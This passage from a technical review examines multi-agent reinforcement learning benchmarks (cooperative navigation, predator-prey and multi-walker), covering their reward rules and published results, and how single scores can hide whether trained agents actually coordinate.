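With three agents, MADDPG reduced the distance by 5 per cent and collisions by 44 per cent. With six, the distances were almost identical and MADDPG had 14 per cent fewer collisions. Lowe and colleagues write in the text that collisions fell by almost half with two agents, but their table covers only three and six, and their description matches the figures for three.

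The absolute distances are hard to interpret because the paper does not fully define them. A distance of 1.767 between a typical landmark and its closest agent would be nearly the full width of the square, so the figure is probably a total over landmarks or agents. Comparing the two algorithms is safer, since their distances were presumably calculated the same way.

That comparison gives little reason to think the centralised critic taught agents to divide the landmarks better. A poor division leaves a landmark uncovered and raises the distance, but the algorithms' distances differed by 5 per cent or less. The clearer advantage was in avoiding collisions. Lowe and colleagues attribute this to easier coordination, which is plausible because an agent has to anticipate a teammate's path to keep clear of it. But they used only three seeds per algorithm, compared with ten for tasks where agents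 clearly succeeded or failed, and did not report how much the results varied between seeds. The difference of 0.005 in distance with six agents may well be chance, and even the larger gap in collisions is uncertain.

MADDPG is still used as a baseline. Jensen and Goppelsroeder (2026), in *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic*, compared it with a version whose critics use information only about an agent and its two nearest teammates. With three agents the two performed almost identically, as expected, because each agent has only two teammates. In larger teams of up to nine, the restricted version earned equal or higher rewards. This suggests that a critic can do without information about distant teammates, but the experiment measured only reward, so it does not show whether the agents covered more landmarks or merely collided less.

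### What one score hides

A single score combines how well the agents divide the landmarks, how precisely they stop and how often they touch. The table below uses the landmarks from the worked example. A landmark counts as covered if an agent is within 0.1 of it. The last column is the sum of the three agents' default rewards for one step.

| Where the agents end up | Total distance | Colliding pairs | Landmarks covered | Summed reward |
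|---|---|---|---|---|
| One on each landmark | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Two on the left landmark, one on the top | 0.94 | 1 | 2 | −2.42 |
| One on the left landmark, one on the top, one far off to the left | 0.94 | 0 | 2 | −1.42 |
| One on the left landmark, one halfway between the others, one far off to the left | 0.94 | 0 | 1 | −1.42 |
| Each 0.31 short of its own landmark | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | −1.42 |

The last three teams all score −1.42. The team in the bottom row has divided the landmarks perfectly and only needs to learn to stop in the right place. In each of the two teams above it, one agent contributes nothing. A researcher who saw only the score could not tell whether a team had failed to coordinate or failed to steer. The count of covered landmarks would also be misleading, because it is lowest for the one team that solved the coordination problem. Researchers need both the count and the distances,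 and preferably a record of which agent was closest to which landmark.

The original code contained a diagnostic function that returned the reward, the number of collisions, the total distance and the number of covered landmarks. Many papers report only the reward. According to Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026), the maintainers made such data available in every MPE2 task in April 2026 because rewards in these tasks generally don't show how effective a policy is. The option is off by default. *MEAL* reports the fraction of landmarks covered, which is easier to understand than a negative return but ignores collisions and treats an agent 0.11 from a landmark the same as one on the far side of the square.

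Getting closer to the targets can also conflict with avoiding collisions. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) therefore treats these as separate objectives. The method trains one network output to predict the coverage reward of a pair of agents' actions and another to predict the collision penalty. When the agents act, the program multiplies the predicted penalty by a weight λ and adds it to the predicted reward. In the paper's example, one action has a predicted reward of 10 and a penalty of −5, and another has 9 and −1. The first action scores higher when λ is 0, but when λ is 0.5 the second scores 8.5 and the first 7.5. Researchers can change λ after training to see how much coverage the team gives up for each reduction in collisions.

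That trade-off can be steep. Wizwand's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Simple Spread N=10*, a collection of benchmark scores, lists results for this method with ten agents. With λ at 0.2, the collision figure was 10.74 and coverage was 27.64 per cent. With λ at 10, the collision figure fell to 1.57, mainly because the team had almost stopped doing the task, and coverage fell to 0.52 per cent. A conventional benchmark score uses local_ratio to fix the relative weight of the two objectives, so a different setting could reverse the ranking of two algorithms.

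Amaya-Corredor and colleagues' theoretical guarantees rest on the simplifying assumption that an agent's movement depends only on its own state and action, so that collisions affect the reward but not the motion. In OpenAI's code, agents that touch also push each other, so the assumption holds while they are apart but fails when the collision penalty applies.

Newer options in the software make scores even harder to compare. Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread* documentation for MPE2 describes a training stage without collision penalties and a setting that ends an episode once every landmark has an agent within 0.1. Because rewards are never positive, ending an episode early can only raise its return or leave it unchanged. So two teams that behave identically up to that point can get different returns if one team's episode ends there and the other team has to stay on the landmarks for the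 remaining steps, losing a little reward for every small error in position.

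## Predator-prey and joint pursuit

The landmarks in cooperative navigation don't move, so a team's score depends only on the layout and the team's actions. In predator-prey the target runs away, and in the original version it gets better at escaping while the predators get better at catching it.

### Rules and rewards

The source code of Farama Foundation's *Simple Tag* defaults to three predators, one prey, two obstacles and a game of 25 steps. The agents start at rest at random positions in the same square as in cooperative navigation. Predators are discs with a radius of 0.075 and the prey is a disc with a radius of 0.05, so a predator touches the prey when their centres are less than 0.125 apart. The obstacles are fixed discs with a radius of 0.2 that agents have to go around.

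A predator has a top speed of 1.0 and an acceleration of 3.0, compared with 1.3 and 4.0 for the prey. Under OpenAI's movement rule, a full push adds 0.3 to a predator's speed in one step and 0.4 to the prey's. A predator needs seven steps to reach top speed from rest, and the prey needs six. At top speed, a predator covers 0.1 per step and the prey covers 0.13.

Every agent observes its own velocity and position, and the relative positions of the obstacles and the other agents. Predators also observe the prey's velocity, which lets them aim ahead of it. As in cooperative navigation, they don't observe each other's velocities.

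At each step, all three predators receive 10 for every contact any of them makes with the prey, and the prey loses 10 per contact. If two predators touch the prey in the same step, each of the three receives 20. The prey stays in the game after a touch, as *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirms for a larger version with eight predators and eight prey. Ten touches can therefore mean ten separate catches, or one catch in which a predator pins the prey against an obstacle for ten steps. A single touch counts as 10 if researchers report the reward per predator, and as 30 if they report the team's total.

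Every predator thus receives the full reward when any one of them touches the prey. A second predator's touch adds another 10 regardless of what the first is doing, so the reward doesn't require predators to catch the prey together. If the prey stood still, each predator could ignore its teammates except to stay out of their way. Predators need to coordinate because the prey is faster than they are and because obstacles and edges limit where it can run.

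Credit assignment is still difficult because every predator receives the same reward of 10 for a catch, whether it made the catch, blocked the escape route or went in the wrong direction.

### Why one predator is not enough

When a lone predator chases a prey that runs directly away from it in open space, the gap grows from the start because the prey accelerates faster. At top speed, the prey moves 0.13 per step and the predator 0.1, so the gap grows by at least 0.03 per step, whatever path the predator takes. If both run in a straight line from rest for a whole episode, the prey covers a distance of 3.03 and the predator 2.32.

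The prey is 1.3 times as fast as a predator, so a predator does better by cutting it off than by chasing it from behind. If θ is the angle between the prey's path and the line from the prey to the predator, then by the sine rule the two can meet only if sin θ is at most 1/1.3, or θ is at most about 50°. Each predator therefore blocks a range of directions about 101° wide. Three predators can block at most 302° of 360°, and the prey can escape through the rest. If all three chase from behind, their ranges overlap and they block little more than one predator would.

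Edges and corners help the predators if the prey will not cross them. The table gives the smallest number of predators that can block every straight escape route. These numbers assume that the agents are points moving at top speed from the start and that there are no obstacles.

| Where the prey is | Directions open to it | Predators needed if the prey is 30% faster | Predators needed if the prey is 100% faster |
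|---|---|---|---|
| In open space | 360° | 4 | 6 |
| At an edge | 180° | 2 | 3 |
| In a corner | 90° | 1 | 2 |

At close range the predators' task is easier than this, because they only need to bring their centres within 0.125 of the prey's. In open space, three evenly spaced predators can block every direction if each is within about 0.74 of a prey that is 30 per cent faster, while two on opposite sides would have to be within 0.20. An obstacle can also take the place of a missing predator. One centred half a unit from the prey blocks about 60° of straight routes, but it can also obstruct the predators.

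The predators therefore mainly have to coordinate their spacing. They need to approach from different sides and arrive at about the same time, even though only one has to touch the prey.

Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested how well plain chasing works when the prey's top speed is 25 per cent higher than the predators'. One team followed a fixed rule of always accelerating straight towards the prey. A second team followed the same rule, but simulated springs between the predators also influenced their positions and speeds. A third team learned with MADDPG. In ten test episodes of 2,000 steps, the three teams scored 1.85, 4.29 and 13.70 respectively. Barton and colleagues call these figures log-scaled but also describe the learned team's advantage as roughly tenfold, so the order of the teams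 is more reliable than the ratios between their scores.

Plain chasing was clearly a poor strategy, but the comparison also favoured the learned team. The prey learned in all three conditions, over 100,000 episodes. It could practise against the chasers' fixed rule throughout training, while the MADDPG predators could adapt to its behaviour.

### The price of leaving the arena

Since the square has no walls, the program deducts points when the prey gets close to the edge or goes beyond it, to stop it from running away for ever. If x is the prey's distance from the centre along one axis, the penalty per step is:

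- 0 if x is below 0.9
- 10(x − 0.9) if x is between 0.9 and 1.0
- e^(2x − 2) from 1.0 onwards, up to a maximum of 10

On each axis, the prey loses 0.5 at a distance of 0.95 from the center, 1 at 1.0 and about 2.7 at 1.5, and the penalty reaches its maximum at about 2.15. The two penalties add up if the prey is outside on both axes. Predators can leave the square without penalty.

The prey can lose fewer points by leaving than by being touched once. If it starts at 0.9 and runs outwards at top speed, it reaches 1.55 after five steps and loses 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.3 and 3.0 points on the way, or about 9.5 in total, compared with 10 for a single touch. It could also wait at exactly 1.0 for nine steps, more than a third of an episode, and lose 9 points. But a prey that starts in the middle and runs straight out for all 25 steps loses about 108 points, nearly as much as for 11 touches.

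How much the predators need each other depends on what the prey has learned about the edge of the arena. A single well-placed predator can trap the prey in a corner if the prey treats the edge as a wall. But if the prey has learned that a short trip outside is worth the penalty, it has open space on every side, and three predators at a distance cannot block every route. The predators' score does not include the prey's boundary penalty, so a reader cannot tell from that score which kind of prey the predators faced.

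### Scores relative to the opponent

Lowe and colleagues paired predators and prey trained with MADDPG or DDPG in all four combinations. They used three predators, three obstacles and three seeds. The table shows the average number of touches per episode.

| Predators | Prey | Prey 30% faster | Prey 100% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | DDPG | 16.1 | 0.405 |
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 11.0 | 0.202 |
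| DDPG | MADDPG | 10.3 | 0.298 |
| DDPG | DDPG | 9.4 | 0.321 |

In the text, Lowe and colleagues compare 16.1 touches with 10.3, but this comparison changes both the predators and the prey. Keeping the prey the same is more informative. MADDPG predators made 71 per cent more touches than DDPG predators against DDPG prey, but only 7 per cent more against MADDPG prey. MADDPG's apparent advantage for training predators therefore depends largely on which prey they chase.

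Which prey are harder to catch also depends on the predators. MADDPG predators touched MADDPG prey less often than DDPG prey (11.0 touches against 16.1), but DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey slightly more often (10.3 against 9.4). With so few seeds, the second difference may be due to chance.

When the prey was twice as fast as the predators, touches fell by a factor of 29 to 54, and the order changed, with DDPG predators now touching MADDPG prey more often than MADDPG predators did. All four averages lie between 0.2 and 0.41, or one touch every two and a half to five episodes. The drop may come from how close the predators must get. If the discs have the same sizes as in the current code, three predators in open space must all get within 0.25 of the faster prey to block its escape, compared with 0.74 for the slower prey. The task had probably become so hard that the scores were weak evidence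 about the algorithms.

Changing how the prey trains can also change the predators' score. Lowe and colleagues warn that an agent can overfit to its opponent, learning a policy that works against that opponent's habits but may fail when they change. As a remedy, they trained agents with two policies each and picked one at random for each episode. In a game with four predators and one obstacle, single-policy predators touched single-policy prey 0.201 times per episode and two-policy prey 0.125 times, a drop of 38 per cent with no change in the predators' own training method.

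Learning curves are hard to read for the same reason. If both sides are still learning, a flat curve can mean that neither is improving or that both are improving equally fast. To compare two predator teams, researchers need to test both against the same prey, and preferably against several different prey, because the ranking may depend on the prey used.

### Random, scripted and slower prey

Many researchers use a prey that doesn't learn, so the predators don't train against a changing opponent. If the predators share one reward, the game can then be modeled as a Dec-POMDP. Scores become easier to compare, but how much coordination the task requires depends on how well the prey flees.

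Prey that moves at random is the easiest to catch. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2020) used random prey in *Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* to focus on cooperation among the predators, and suggested that this was why most algorithms had similar results. Even if random prey is faster than the predators, it doesn't use its speed to escape, so a single predator can often catch it. The score then mostly reflects how quickly the predators steer towards a target.

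Peng, Rashid and colleagues (2020), in *FACMAC*, wrote a rule for the prey instead. At each step, the prey samples positions and moves to the one farthest from the nearest predator. It does not plan ahead, so predators can learn to exploit its habits. Peng and colleagues also joined opposite edges of the arena, so that an agent leaving on the right comes back on the left. This removes the boundary penalty and the corners where one predator could trap the prey. They also limited each agent's view so that it saw the others only about 60 per cent of the time.

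Another option is to train the prey beforehand and then freeze its policy. This prey can be a harder opponent than one that follows a simple rule, but a score against it means little to anyone who doesn't have the same trained network. The predators can also overfit to it, as they can to a scripted prey.

The documentation for *Simple Tag* in MPE2, newer software from the Farama Foundation, describes an optional training schedule in which the prey moves at 50, 75 and finally 100 per cent of its full speed. Its top speeds in the first two stages are 0.65 and 0.975, below the predators' 1.0, so a lone predator can catch it in a long enough chase. Teamwork becomes necessary only in the last stage, when the prey is faster than the predators. Predators could learn to chase straight at the prey in the earlier stages and then have to unlearn it.

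Another option ends the episode once predators are touching every prey at the same time. In the default game, which has one prey, the episode then ends at the first touch. Unlike in cooperative navigation, ending early can never raise the team's return, because the predators' rewards are never negative. A low score under this option may come from a team that caught the prey immediately.

### Rewards for getting close

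Touches are rare early in training, so some researchers also reward predators for approaching the prey. The Farama Foundation's code includes such a reward, but it is off by default.

Zhou and colleagues based the shared reward on the distance between the prey and the closest predator, and added a bonus for a capture, which ended the episode. As in cooperative navigation, when an agent is not the closest, its movement does not immediately change the reward. One predator that stays near the prey can earn most of the distance reward for the whole team, so the others add to the reward only if they help it get closer or complete the capture.

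Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling the Dynamic Joint Policy of Teammates with Attention Multi-agent DDPG*, combined a distance reward with 10 points for a catch. They also tested a rule that sends every predator to the prey's current position. Over 50 runs, the rule averaged 1.903 and MADDPG 1.920. Predators that ignored one another did almost as well as MADDPG, so its score is not evidence of coordination in this version of the task. Mao and colleagues' own method, whose critic gives more weight to the teammates' actions that matter most, scored between 3.0 and 4.0 depending on its settings. Useful teamwork could explain the higher score, although better interception by each predator could also explain part of it.

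*Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) combines a distance reward with local rewards. It places 20 predators, 10 prey and 10 obstacles on an 8-by-8 grid. Each predator earns a reward for moving closer to its nearest prey and receives a small penalty at every step. Predators on the same prey's cell split the capture reward equally, so a second predator halves the first one's share and adds nothing to the team's total. This version tests whether predators can spread out over many targets, which makes it closer to cooperative navigation than to joint pursuit.

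### Captures that take several predators

Other versions build the need for teamwork into the rules. In *A Maximum Mutual Information Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2020) put 16 prey in a square lattice and set the number of predators that must catch a prey at the same moment. When there were three predators, one was enough to catch a prey, so they could divide the prey among themselves. When there were two or four, each catch took two predators, which had to pick the same prey and arrive together. The team earns 10 points per prey at first. After it has caught all 16, they reappear and the reward doubles. The first round is worth 160 points and the second 320, so a slightly faster team can score much higher.

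In *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), capturing a prey on the grid takes two predators and happens automatically once both have it within range. The prey stays put 30 per cent of the time and otherwise tries to move in a random direction, but it never steps into a predator's range. The first predator to arrive loses nothing by waiting for a teammate, so the main difficulty is choosing the same prey.

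*Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) requires predators to surround the prey so that it cannot move, which takes four predators in the middle of the grid. Each predator sees the prey only within the 3 by 3 area around itself and never sees its teammates. The reward is 10 for a capture, -0.5 for a failed attempt, and -0.01 for each step. Predators that cannot see one another have little chance of surrounding the prey without messages, so this version mainly tests communication.

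### Penalties for hunting alone

Penalising failed solo attempts can lead to relative overgeneralisation, in which agents avoid the best joint action because it turns out badly when a partner doesn't join in. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2019) introduces a task designed around this problem. Eight predators hunt eight randomly moving prey on a 10 by 10 grid, and a predator next to a prey can choose a special catch action. If two predators do so together, the team earns 10 and both leave the grid with their prey, so a team can make at most four catches, for a return of 40. If a predator tries alone, the team receives a penalty p, which the paper varies between 0 and −2.

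Let q be the chance that a second predator joins an attempt. The expected reward of an attempt is 10q + p(1 − q). Suppose that, early in training, a teammate is next to the same prey half the time and then chooses the catch action one time in five, so that q is 0.1. An attempt is then worth 1 on average if p is 0, 0.1 if p is −1, and −0.8 if p is −2. In the last case, the predators learn to leave the prey alone before they learn to hunt in pairs.

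VDN estimates the team's return by adding up a separate value for each agent's action. Without a penalty, it did as well as DCG, Böhmer and colleagues' own method, but it became less reliable as the penalty grew and failed completely at −1.5. At −2, independent Q-learning and QMIX, a more flexible relative of VDN, also ended with a return of 0. DCG learned near-optimal behaviour in every run. It adds a value for each pair of agents' actions, so it can represent that catching is good together and bad alone. However, DCG agents exchange messages at every step to find the best combination of actions, while agents trained with the other three methods act on their own observations, so the comparison tests communication during play as well as learning.

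*Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a similar task and describes a typical failure in which all the predators crowd into a corner of the grid and stop exploring.

Böhmer and colleagues also built a version in which one predator can catch prey alone, so the difficulty lies in sharing information. At each step a coin toss decides whether a catch gives a reward of +1 or −1, and predators can see the result only near an indicator in one corner. Agents that act separately do best by finding the indicator and herding prey towards it. Agents that exchange messages can leave one teammate by the indicator while the others hunt elsewhere.

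Peng and colleagues added the solo penalty to the continuous game with three predators and a scripted prey. A touch scores 10 if a second predator is close enough and loses 1 if none is, so touching has a positive average reward if a teammate is nearby more than one time in eleven. MADDPG and the standard version of FACMAC, their own algorithm, learned nothing useful. FACMAC's critic combines one value per agent, with the restriction that the team's value never falls when an agent's own value rises, so it cannot represent an action that is good or bad depending on what a teammate does. When Peng and colleagues removed the restriction, the predators learned to capture the prey. When any single touch scored 10, with the same physics and fleeing rule, FACMAC performed about equally well with and without the restriction.

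## Multi-walker and the shared load

Under the default rules of multi-walker, the episode ends for the whole team if one robot falls, whereas a predator that wanders off in predator-prey does little harm if its teammates still catch the prey. The walkers also affect each other physically, because the package rests on all of them and shifts whenever one moves.

### Rules

PettingZoo's *Multiwalker*, now in version 9, has by default three two-legged robots that must carry a package to the right. According to *From Solo to Symphony*, the walkers start upright and equally spaced on randomly uneven ground, and each gets a small random push to the head. The package is longer for larger teams. At each step, a walker sets four forces between −1 and 1, one for each hip and knee. An episode lasts at most 500 steps.

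Each walker observes 31 numbers:

| Count | What the numbers describe |
|---|---|
| 4 | The angle, turning speed and velocity of its own body |
| 10 | The angles and speeds of its joints, and whether each foot touches the ground |
| 10 | Simulated laser readings of the space in front of and below it |
| 4 | The relative positions of its left and right neighbours |
| 3 | Its position relative to the package, and the package's angle |

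Of the 31 values in each walker's observation, the first 24 describe its own body and surroundings, and only seven describe its teammates and the load. The program adds a little random noise to those seven. A walker at the end of the row receives zeros for its missing neighbour. With three walkers, the rear one doesn't sense the front one directly, but the angle of the package gives it some indirect information.

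The list leaves out the neighbours' speeds and how fast the package is turning. A walker without memory therefore can't tell whether a tilted package is levelling out or about to slide off.

### The reward and its ceiling

At each step, the program calculates a reward for each walker from four parts:

- the distance the package has moved to the right since the last step, multiplied by a factor that is 1 by default
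- −100 for every walker if the package falls, if it passes the left edge of the terrain or, by default, if any walker falls
- a further −10 for a walker that falls
- −5 times the change in the angle of the walker's head

By default, the environment then averages these rewards and gives every walker the result. If one of three walkers falls, their penalties are −110, −100 and −100, so each receives −103.3. If the package goes off the right edge, the episode ends without a bonus or a penalty.

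The distances add up to the package's net movement, so a team gains nothing by rocking it back and forth. Changes in head angle also cancel when a walker straightens up again. If no walker falls, the return is therefore almost entirely the distance between the package's starting and ending positions.

The maximum score is less clear. PettingZoo gives about 300 as the total for an optimal policy on terrain of length 75, but the default length is 200. MOMAland's *MO-MultiwalkerStability*, a version with two separate rewards, gives 0.46 as the most a team can earn for progress in one step. At that rate, a team can earn at most 230 points within the default limit of 500 steps. If MOMAland's figure is right, a score of 200 under that limit is close to the best possible, even though it is only two thirds of the optimum PettingZoo documents.

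### Matching speed and height

A walker has to match its neighbours' speed to stay under the package. If the front walker goes faster, it can move out from under the load, and if it goes more slowly, the walker behind can run into it. The walkers also have to keep their heads at similar heights, because the package tilts towards the lowest one, so on uneven ground a walker's best leg movements depend on where its neighbours are standing. As Kim and colleagues point out, a walker that learns to move forward while ignoring the others may make them fall.

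The team also depends on every walker staying upright. If each walker independently has a 95 per cent chance of doing so through an episode, a team of three all stay upright 0.95³ ≈ 86 per cent of the time, and a team of ten 60 per cent of the time. For ten walkers to do as well as three, each would need a 98.5 per cent chance. Even 95 per cent is demanding, since in a 500-step episode it means a walker can fall only about once in 9,700 steps.

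Falls are unlikely to be independent in the real task. One robot's stumble can tip the package onto the next, while a steady neighbour may hold the load up long enough for a robot to recover. The calculation is still a useful baseline for robots that neither help nor hinder each other.

### Why a team may stand still

A team that stands still earns about 0, while a team of three loses 103.3 points if one walker falls. At the top rate of 0.46 points per step, the team has to walk for 225 steps, nearly half an episode, to make up for a fall. At half that speed it needs 449. With a discount factor of 0.99, a later fall counts for less, so a team at top speed breaks even after about 117 steps.

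Early in training, the robots fall almost at once. They can first improve by learning not to fall, which raises their score from about −100 to 0. Learning to walk from there is harder. Suppose a team of two earns 150 for a successful walk and loses 105 if one robot falls early on. Trying to walk then beats standing still only if the team succeeds more than 41 per cent of the time. A team that is still learning may succeed far less often, so its algorithm makes steps forward less likely, and the robots get less of the practice they need.

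It is also hard for one robot to give up standing still on its own. If it starts walking while its teammates stay put, it can tip the package and get the whole team penalised. As in the climbing game, the better plan may require several agents to change their behaviour at once.

In *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Chu and Ye (2017) tested a related task in which six agents each controlled one leg of a simulated ant. Each agent earned 1 point per step for surviving, and the ant learned to stand nearly still. It scored about 3,000 points, which is what six agents collect over 500 steps from survival alone. When Chu and Ye cut the survival reward to 0.05 and reduced the penalty for movement, three of the four methods they tested produced high scores, and the fourth still learned only to stand. Multi-walker has no survival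 reward, but a large penalty for falling can also lead agents to stand still.

### Walking and walking together

A high score in multi-walker shows that the robots can walk and coordinate with each other, but one algorithm may outscore another only because its robots are better at walking.

A single-walker baseline can separate walking skill from coordination. Researchers would first train one robot to carry a package alone, and record how far it gets and how often it falls. They would then put copies of the trained robot under a shared package without further training. Suppose the lone robot stays upright in 95 per cent of episodes. Three copies that didn't affect each other would all stay upright in 86 per cent. If they manage only 40 per cent, the difference comes from carrying the load together. If joint training then raises the figure to 80 per cent, the robots have probably learned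 to adapt to each other. Researchers would test one of them alone again to rule out a general improvement in walking.

In *From Solo to Symphony*, researchers trained a single robot to carry a package and recorded an average return of 197.18. They then trained a neural network to imitate this robot and gave each of two walkers a frozen copy. During 5 million steps of joint training, each walker learned a correction to add to its copy's actions. The researchers tested the method with MATD3 and HATD3, two existing algorithms descended from MADDPG. Compared with training from scratch, the final return rose by 91.51 per cent with HATD3 and 11.97 per cent with MATD3, averaged over three seeds.

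The gain with HATD3 suggests that much of its original difficulty was in learning to walk under a load. Comparing the two algorithms when both are trained from scratch would therefore partly measure how quickly each learns to walk. However, the improved teams also benefited from the lone robot's training, which the comparison did not count in their 5 million steps. The corrections were also large enough to reverse even a full-strength force, so the final teams may have kept only part of the original gait.

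The researchers added up the walkers' rewards, so the lone robot's score of 197.18 is not directly comparable with a team's score in the same paper. Two robots that moved their package as far would score about 394. The lone robot also had no noise in its observations, no teammates in its way and a package of a different length. The researchers did not report how two unmodified copies performed in multi-walker. In another task, where two running robots were joined by elastic cords, unmodified copies failed to control their bodies.

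Park (2020), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Walkers*, found that PPO settings tuned for one walker also worked for several, and that settings tuned for several also worked for one. This is consistent with the tasks being hard for many of the same reasons, although good PPO settings can also carry over between tasks that require different skills.

### Settings that change the test

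The option terminate_on_fall decides whether one fall ends the episode. If researchers turn it off, a walker that falls loses 10 points, or 3.3 points per walker after averaging, as long as the package stays up. At top speed, a team of three makes up for that in eight steps instead of 225, so it can learn to carry on without a fallen member. Another option, remove_on_fall, takes the fallen walker out of the simulation so it can't get in the way of the others.

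How well the remaining walkers can carry the package depends on which one fell. If the package starts centred over three equally spaced walkers, the outer two can still hold it when the middle one falls. If an outer walker falls, the package's centre of mass lies directly above the middle walker, which is now the end support, so a small movement can tip it. After a fall, the task partly tests how well the walkers recover from losing a teammate.

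The shared_reward option has less effect than its name suggests, because even with it off, every walker receives the same reward for the package's movement and the same −100 when the episode fails. The option only determines whether the walkers average their penalties for head tilt and the extra 10-point penalty for a fall. With the other settings at their defaults, turning it off means that a walker that falls loses 110 and its two teammates lose 100 each, instead of all three losing 103.3. A comparison of shared and local rewards in this version therefore tests only a small change in credit assignment. The option matters more if terminate_on_fall is off, because the walker that falls then either loses 10 points by itself or shares the loss with its teammates.

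MOMAland splits the task into two objectives. The team earns one reward for distance and another, always zero or negative, for keeping the package's angle steady. Both include the penalties for falls and drops. The steadiness reward is closer to a measure of coordination, since the package's angle depends on the heights of several walkers. But a team can get a perfect steadiness score by not moving, so that score means little without the distance reward.

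The scales of the two rewards also differ. The largest steadiness penalty in one step is 0.01567, or at most 7.8 points over 500 steps, compared with up to 230 for distance. If researchers add the two rewards without rescaling them, they get nearly the same task as before. For steadiness to matter as much as distance, they would have to multiply the steadiness penalty by about 29.

### The results of 2017

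In the original task from Gupta and colleagues, an episode ended when the package touched the ground or the team reached the edge of the terrain, so a fallen walker did not necessarily end it. They trained teams of three with TRPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy, and compared three arrangements:

- one central policy that saw every walker's observations and chose all the actions
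- a separate policy for each walker, trained on its own observations
- one shared policy, which each walker applied to its own observations

Both arrangements in which the walkers acted on their own observations did better than the central policy. The central policy had more information, but it also had to learn from a much larger input, so the result does not mean that information about teammates was useless.

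With the shared policy, a network with memory did far better than one that reacted only to the current observation. Memory lets a walker work out how fast its neighbours and the package are moving by comparing their successive positions, which should help with coordination. It can also help a walker keep its balance, but the experiment did not test a lone walker, which would have shown how much of the gain came from better balance.

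The researchers adjusted these scores so that a random policy would get zero. Random walkers soon drop the package, so a team that stood still would score well above zero, and a positive score does not prove that the walkers learned to walk. Better evidence is that the researchers observed the trained walkers coordinating to push the package forward without dropping it.

They also compared shared and local rewards in this task, but did not explain which walker counts as responsible for a failure when three robots hold up the same package. It could be the robot that stumbled, the one whose speed unbalanced the package, or all three. The result is hard to apply to later versions of the task without knowing which definition they used.

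In another comparison, TRPO did better than DDPG when both used a shared policy. Gupta and colleagues suspected that stale experience in the replay buffer held DDPG back. They also extended the task to teams of up to ten, using a curriculum that gradually increased the team size.

Chu and Ye obtained a different ranking in the same year. They used two walkers, gave 1 for carrying the package forward and −5 for a fall or drop, and trained for 4 million steps. An episode ended if either robot fell. They compared MADDPG with three variants in which the walkers shared a policy:

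| Method | Critics | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | One per walker, with separate policies | Among the two highest scores |
| V1 | One per walker | Among the two highest scores |
| V0 | One shared critic | Poor |
| V2 | Shared lower layers, separate outputs | Poor |

Teams trained with MADDPG or V1 carried the package successfully. TRPO with a shared policy scored lower, although Chu and Ye thought it might catch up with more training. They attribute V0's poor result to the local rewards. V0's single critic receives the same joint observations and actions for both walkers but must predict a different return for each. If both walkers received the average reward, as they do by default today, this conflict would disappear and V0 might rank higher.

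The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because the critics in MADDPG and its variants take every walker's actions as input, while those in Gupta and colleagues' DDPG experiment did not. This could explain why methods based on DDPG beat TRPO in one paper and lost in the other. But the team size and the penalty also differed, and Chu and Ye did not report how much their results varied between runs.

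### Later results

Kim and colleagues' method, VM3-AC, rewards agents for acting in ways that their teammates can predict. Its largest advantage over other methods was in multi-walker, tested with teams of three and four walkers over seven seeds. The walkers shared a reward of 10 times the distance the package moved, but each walker's penalty of 10 for a fall or drop was local. Kim and colleagues attribute the advantage to better coordination. To test this, they removed the shared random signal that links the agents' actions during training, and returns fell at both team sizes. This is reasonable evidence that the signal helped, but it may have done so partly by making the walkers explore in step, which could also have taught them to walk sooner.

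Messages can help walkers too. *HAMMER* (Gupta, Srinivasaraghavan and colleagues, 2021; a different Gupta) added a central agent that saw all the observations and sent each walker a single number at every step. Over five seeds, walkers with these messages clearly outperformed independent learners. Each walker received a local reward of −100 if it fell, −100 if the package fell, and 1 for every step taken. If "step" means a time step, a walker could earn 500 points by standing still, and the messages may have helped the team stay upright rather than make progress. If it means a step forward, the result is stronger evidence of joint walking.

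The most recent experiment, in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sintes, Bušić and Zhu, 2026), used PettingZoo's version with two walkers. The paper reports that a completely failed episode has a return of −110, a team that can stand but barely moves gets about 0, and one that consistently walks towards the goal gets about 150. Policies trained with delayed observations lost very little return when the researchers switched to delayed actions, but longer delays lowered the return.

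During a delay, each walker could use its last observation and a record of its own actions since then to estimate how its body had moved, but it had no record of its neighbour's actions. Longer delays therefore make both balancing and coordination harder. Testing a single walker with the same delays would show how much of the drop came from balance.

The rewards in these papers differ enough to change which behaviour pays:

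| Source | Reward for progress | Penalty for failure | How walkers receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues (2017) | 1 for moving forward | −100 for a dropped package | Shared and local versions |
| Chu and Ye | 1 for moving forward | −5 for a fall or drop | Locally |
| Kim and colleagues | 10 times the distance | −10 for a fall or drop | Progress shared, penalties local |
| *HAMMER* | 1 per step taken | −100 for the walker that falls, or for all if the package drops | Locally |
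| *From Solo to Symphony* | Distance | −100 for each walker, −10 more for one that falls | As a sum |
| Sintes and colleagues | Distance | −100 for each walker, −10 more for one that falls | As an average |

In Chu and Ye's version, five rewards for moving forward make up for a fall, so even clumsy attempts to walk can earn more reward than they lose. In the 2017 Stanford version, making up for a dropped package takes a hundred such rewards, so a cautious team has much more reason to stand still. An algorithm that explores boldly could rank above others under the first reward but below them under the second, even if it teaches robots to work together equally well in both.

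## Whether high scores require coordination

Researchers who introduce a new algorithm often report its return on these tasks and conclude that the trained agents coordinate. A high return supports that conclusion only if three other things are true:

- A team whose members ignored one another could not have earned the same return.
- The team's lead over such a baseline comes from coordination, and not from better steering or a less noisy training signal.
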